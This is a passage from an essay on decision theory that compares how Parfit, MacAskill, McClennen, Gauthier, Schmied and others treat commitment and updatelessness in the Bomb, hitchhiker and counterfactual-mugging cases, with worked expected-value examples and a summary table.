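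Suppose, however, that the universe is so large that it contains N copies of you facing the same choice with their own calculators, and that you care about the total that all of you win. Your choice is evidence about what every copy who saw "true" will do. If X is true, there are 0.99N of them, and they win $0.99N. If X is false, there are only 0.01N of them, and they lose $10N. An EDT agent who has updated gives these outcomes probabilities of 99% and 1%, and gets

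0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ $0.88N.

She takes the bet. Her mistake is to use the calculator's reliability twice, once in becoming 99% sure of X and again in counting the copies who saw "true". If she keeps the prior of 50%, the sum becomes

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N,

and she declines. So an EDT agent who cares about all her copies should leave the updating out and let the number of copies in each case do its work.

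In an exchange under his 2026 post, Schmied replies that the argument depends on there being copies. A single agent who updates expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000 − 0.99 × $1 = $9.01, so she declines the bet without relying on her prior. He concludes that the disagreement is really about what exists and what matters, and that "how updateless should we be?" is a poor way to put it.

Schmied also questions how far back the argument can take us. The commenter had suggested that an agent who ignored most of what she has learned might no longer know that her values are common in the universe, and might have to give more weight to other values. Schmied answers that she wouldn't know the universe was large either. We learned that from physicists, and an agent who keeps their findings but discards everything else is "selectively updateless". He says he is still unsure about this, but the objection is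 a good one. The argument needs a prior that already includes a large universe full of copies, so it can't show that the right past self is one who knew nothing. It also doesn't apply to Bomb as MacAskill wrote it, where the person looking at the bomb is the last one in the universe and has no crowd of copies whose calculators she could count.

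## Can the benefits of commitment be kept without calling the fatal choice rational?

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a person gains by being committed before a predictor examines her. Critics deny that she acts rationally if she then takes Left with a live bomb in it. Several writers have tried to keep the benefit of commitment without calling that choice rational. Their proposals have different implications for the traveller who has reached town, the person Omega asks for $100 after the coin lands tails, and the person looking at the bomb.

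### Rational irrationality

Parfit, after whom the hitchhiker case is named, gave the simplest answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which is that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short while. He then tells the robber to go ahead, and because threats no longer move him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational because the irrationality it caused protects his family, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational.

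Parfit used the term "rational irrationality" for cases where it is rational to make oneself act irrationally. The selfish traveller in the desert has an excellent reason to become someone who will pay. Paying once she reaches town is irrational, but being disposed to do so saved her life. Similarly, the person facing the bomb should take Right. Before the forecast, however, it would have been rational for her to swallow a drug that would make her take Left, even though in one case out of 10²⁴ she would then irrationally burn to death.

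Taking the drug and acting under its influence are different acts at different times, so there is no contradiction here. But only people who took the drug benefit from it. The person Omega asks for $100 first hears of the game after the coin toss, so she never had a chance to change herself. Parfit's view gives her no reason to behave as if she had.

It also has an uncomfortable consequence. The desert has no such drug, and a selfish traveller's surest way to become someone who pays may be to start believing that paying is rational. If Parfit is right, that belief is false, so the true theory of rationality would imply that she should stop believing that very theory. Parfit did not think such a consequence refuted a theory. Schwarz accepts a similar result for the transparent boxes, where he thinks people who choose irrationally usually end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares had this sort of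 result in mind when they imagined a parent hiding decision theory textbooks from a daughter.

### Separate verdicts for acts and people

MacAskill agrees with Parfit that the act is irrational, but thinks the label is inaccurate because nothing in these cases is both rational and irrational. The irrational act comes from a disposition that is rational to have. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he generalises this into global expected utility theory. On this theory, we can evaluate characters, motives, dispositions and sets of rules as well as acts, and the right one in each category is whichever maximises expected utility. He favours the causal version.

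MacAskill's example is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is the right act, assuming the other player would spend her winnings badly. It may still be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance if you will play repeatedly or if others can tell what you are like. MacAskill says similar things are true of blackmail and the hitchhiker. So the traveller in town would do better to keep her money, although if she may ever need another lift, she has reason to be someone who pays. The person asked for $100 should keep it, and the person choosing between Left and Right should take Right.

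MacAskill also mentions a theory modelled on rule consequentialism, which judges rules by their results and acts only by whether they conform to the best rules. Under that theory, if the best rule includes "take Left on seeing a bomb", then taking Left in Bomb is right. His own theory judges each act directly, so a good rule can't make a fatal act right.

But MacAskill's theory must specify when it evaluates a disposition, as well as whether it is evaluating a disposition or an act. Before the forecast, a disposition to take Left was worth having. By the time the person sees the bomb, the predictor is long dead, and nobody will ever forecast her behaviour again. From then on the disposition can only kill her, so by causal standards it is now as bad as the act. MacAskill can say that she had the right disposition and is about to do the wrong thing only if he judges the disposition from a specified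 earlier time.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran also treats the rationality of an act and the rationality of a decision procedure as separate questions. His paper *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories* sorts theories by the point or points where they place a hypothetical intervention in the chain of events leading to a choice. In Bomb, intervening on the act favours Right, and intervening on the procedure that the predictor examined favours Left. Both calculations are correct. Someone who thinks both points matter to rationality has to accept that the two standards can conflict and that they cannot then satisfy both.

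Bentham's Bulldog removes the conflict by limiting decision theory to which decisions are wise, excluding both desirable dispositions and the programming of AI systems. One reader of his post calls this a way to "define your way to victory". The complaint is partly fair, because if the dispute were only about what to call decision theory, the outcome wouldn't matter to the person in front of the boxes.

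### Should the levels agree?

Demski thinks that the separation does not weaken the main argument for FDT. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, he says that the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, which should take the best actions. Under CDT these levels conflict, since its followers would often choose to use FDT on later problems. He thinks that distinguishing the levels carefully only makes this conflict easier to see.

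He also uses MacAskill's theory against him. If we may evaluate anything, we may evaluate the output of a person's algorithm for a particular input. When the input is a bomb in Left, the best output is "Left" by both causal and evidential standards, provided that changing the output would also change what the predictor's simulation did. So a global theorist has to say that "Left" is the right output for her algorithm and Right is the right box for her to take, though it is hard to see how she could do both.

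MacAskill could reply that the algorithm and her act are two different things, since the algorithm ran twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the boxes, whereas her act happens once. Similarly, a shop's policy of accepting every return can be right, without paradox, even though today's return loses money. But he can't offer both verdicts as guidance, because she has only one choice to make. He gives priority to the act, which the idea of a global theory neither requires nor rules out.

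Demski also cannot require the levels to agree in every case. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn FDT's followers at the stake, and there even an FDT agent should hope that her daughter adopts a different theory. Schelling's robber is a less contrived case, since he gives any rational person a reason to stop being rational for fifteen minutes. Demski would probably exclude both cases as unfair. His claim would then be that the levels should agree when predictors respond only to what people do. That claim is attractive, but a theory of rationality could reject it without being incoherent.

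### Plans that someone really adopted

McClennen and Gauthier reject the split for the opposite reason. They think it can be rational to carry out a costly step of a good plan.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen contrasts a resolute chooser with a sophisticated one. The sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The resolute chooser decides to sail past the Sirens and then does so without being tied. McClennen rejects, on practical grounds, the principle that a person partway through a plan should judge the remainder as if she were starting from that point. A resolute traveller in the desert would spend $1,000 on getting home. A sophisticated one would spend $1,200 if a lawyer there charged $200 for a contract binding her to pay, and would die if there were no lawyer.

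So McClennen can call the traveller rational both in the desert and at the cash machine. However, his argument depends on her having made a plan. If the driver looked at her in silence and explained his terms only in town, she had made no plan and may keep her money. The person asked for $100 made no plan either. Neither did the person facing the bomb, so she should take Right. The critics want that verdict, but here it depends only on her not having made a plan. If she had heard about the boxes a week before the forecast and resolved to take Left, McClennen's reasoning would support taking Left, even though she would burn.

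Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) relies on dispositions, which a person can have without ever adopting a plan. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her at each moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Suppose two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, a straightforward maximiser deceives one of them with probability *s*, and in all other meetings both players defect. Then

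EV(constrained) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*s*,

EV(straightforward) = 1 + 2*rs*.

The constrained maximisers do better when *p*/*s* is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*. If they make up half the population, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are deceived. If they are one in a hundred, they must do so more than 101 times as often. The disposition is therefore advantageous only if it is fairly common or people's dispositions are very easy to detect.

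Gauthier then moved from the disposition to the act by holding that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Applied to everything a predictor might reward, this would make it rational for someone with the right dispositions to pay the driver, pay Omega and burn. Schelling's robber case shows the problem. It was rational for the man to put himself in a state in which he told a robber to shoot his children, but it would be odd to call that remark rational. Gauthier's later test avoids this result. The traveller passes it and the person about to burn fails it, as before. Someone who pays Omega on tails also fails, because she is worse off than if she had never been disposed to pay.

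### One commitment to cover the rest

Schmied in effect extends McClennen's idea to plans nobody made. Schmied's "great commitment" is an actual commitment to honour hypothetical ones, so a person who has made it pays the driver, pays Omega and takes Left.

Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which studies which choices are rational, from what he calls commitment theory, which studies "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". On his view, a person who takes Left is being loyal to her past self. Commitment theory gives the same practical advice as FDT, and a causal decision theorist can accept that advice without believing that anyone influences the past. Schmied prefers his theory to MacAskill's partly because it consists of one idea, whereas MacAskill evaluates rules, characters and motives separately. It also applies to situations no one foresaw. He regards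 ordinary rules and dispositions as imperfect approximations of a procedure that works out the right commitment afresh each time.

It is an open question whether people can do this. Schmied points out that telling yourself to get up early can get you out of bed when you don't feel like it, so thinking now does affect what you do later. But he admits that whether this would work in front of a bomb is an empirical question. In a comment under Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), an imaginary character, Alice, suggests deciding to precommit, since Omega can inspect the algorithm people use to decide. Her friend Bob has no objection but doesn't find the idea very useful, because they are unlikely ever to meet Omega. One of Schmied's readers reported that part of his mind began trying to make the great commitment as he read the invitation, while another part screamed that it would be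 extremely stupid to do so without thinking.

Wei Dai objects that Schmied concedes the most important point in the dispute, the meaning of "rational". Dai isn't sure what the word implies, but he takes it to be about what one should do. Before conceding that people should make their future selves irrational, he would want to rule out a more elegant account on which we "simply do what is rational at all times". Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for choices and one for commitments. He offers the framing to start conversations with people who reject FDT, though he told Dai he hadn't had any such conversations yet. Dai worried that the framing would win some quick agreement but cause lasting confusion about the concept.

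Schmied doesn't think the framing ultimately works either because, as he says in a footnote, nobody can avoid metaphysics. Anyone who wants to show that Left is the correct choice, and not merely the loyal one, must say whether unrealised branches exist in some sense and whether a person is identical with the computation she carries out. The framing postpones those questions. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to commit, but someone looking at the bomb still has only loyalty as a reason to choose Left.

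The appeal to loyalty then raises its own dilemma. She may care about keeping faith with her past self, as Schmied's narrator does when he says that he would hate himself for taking Right. If she cares about this more than about staying alive, taking Left may be best by her own values, and CDT can recommend it without commitment theory. If she doesn't care that much, she burns to death for something that matters less to her than her life.

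The table sets out how the proposals apply, assuming the traveller made a plan in the desert, and the other two people made none.

| Proposal | Traveller in town | Asked for $100 on tails | Facing the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational irrationality | Paying is irrational; becoming a payer was rational | Keep it | Right |
| Global CDT | Paying is the wrong act, from a disposition that may be worth having | Keep it | Right |
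| Two questions | Act: keep the fare. Procedure: pay | Act: keep it. Procedure: pay | Act: Right. Procedure: Left |
| Resolute choice | Pay | Keep it | Right |
| Gauthier's later test | Pay | Keep it | Right |
| Commitment theory, if she made the great commitment | Pay | Pay | Left, out of loyalty |

### Changing one's mind at the last moment

All the proposals that end with Right raise the question of why an agent shouldn't commit fully beforehand and then back out in the rare case where a bomb turns up. A commenter under Schmied's post recommends roughly this. He says that something has already gone wrong by the time an FDT agent sees the bomb, and he answers "lol no" when considering whether she should keep following FDT.

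Whether this works depends on what the predictor can detect. Suppose the traveller values her life at $1,000,000 and sincerely resolves to pay the driver $1,000, but has a 10% chance of changing her mind in town. A driver who perfectly predicts what she will do at the cash machine gives her a lift only if she will pay. Her expected value is then 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, almost $100,000 less than if she were certain to pay. A driver who can detect only whether she is sincere at the time always takes her. She then pays $900 on average, so her expected value is $999,100, which is $100 more than if she were certain to pay.

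But she can't plan to profit in this way. Gregory Kavka showed why in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would be paid before the afternoon and wouldn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. But you know this at midnight, and it is hard to intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do. Similarly, a traveller who plans to be sincere until she reaches town and then keep the fare isn't sincere, so only someone who changes her mind unexpectedly gets both the lift and the money.

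Bomb's predictor is like the first driver, because she forecasts the act itself, including any late change of mind. If her forecast is accurate, "Commit to Left, but take Right if there is a bomb" is just the policy of taking Right.

Even if the person won't deviate, it still makes sense to advise her, because she is able to. Some people disagree and compare her to a circuit that is already wired, but this confuses what she will do with what she can do. You may be certain that an honest friend will return a lost wallet, although nothing prevents her from keeping it, and she can still wonder what she ought to do. The predictor only needs it to be true that the person will take Left, not that she is unable to take Right. So "you should take Right" can be true of someone who is about to take Left, and following that advice would save her life.

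However, people who would listen to the adviser are a different case. If someone would follow his advice to take Right on seeing a bomb, an accurate predictor has allowed for that, so she was almost certain to find one. An adviser who tells everyone facing a bomb to take Right costs each of these people $100 and saves only the few the predictor misread. If he were known for saying nothing, more boxes would be empty. But if he were standing beside a particular person who could see a bomb, he would surely speak. His best policy therefore differs from his best act, just as hers does.

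So Parfit and MacAskill can consistently say that Left is the irrational choice and that it was good to be someone who would make it. But they can't expect the benefit to go to a person who accepts their verdict and always does what she thinks is rational. It goes to people who are wrong about rationality, are bound, or are moved by something else. Dai wants a single account of rationality partly to avoid this result.

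The most practical option may be to care about something besides one's own payoff. Suppose someone cares about honouring unmade commitments roughly as much as she cares about $50,000. She pays the driver his $1,000, pays Omega $100 and leaves $1,000 behind in the transparent box. Given what she cares about, these choices are rational even by CDT's standards. Schwarz's proposal to design agents who care about others works similarly. When she faces the bomb, she cares more about her life than about the commitment, so she gives up $100 to avoid it, as the predictor foresaw.

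That exemption puts only $100 at risk in Bomb, but she could lose much more in other cases. If the driver in the desert wants $500,000, he will predict that she wouldn't pay and leave her there. The predictor who wakes only those willing to cut off a leg thirty years later would not wake her. A person can have the benefits of commitment without being willing to burn to death, but only where the predictor asks for no more than she would really give up.
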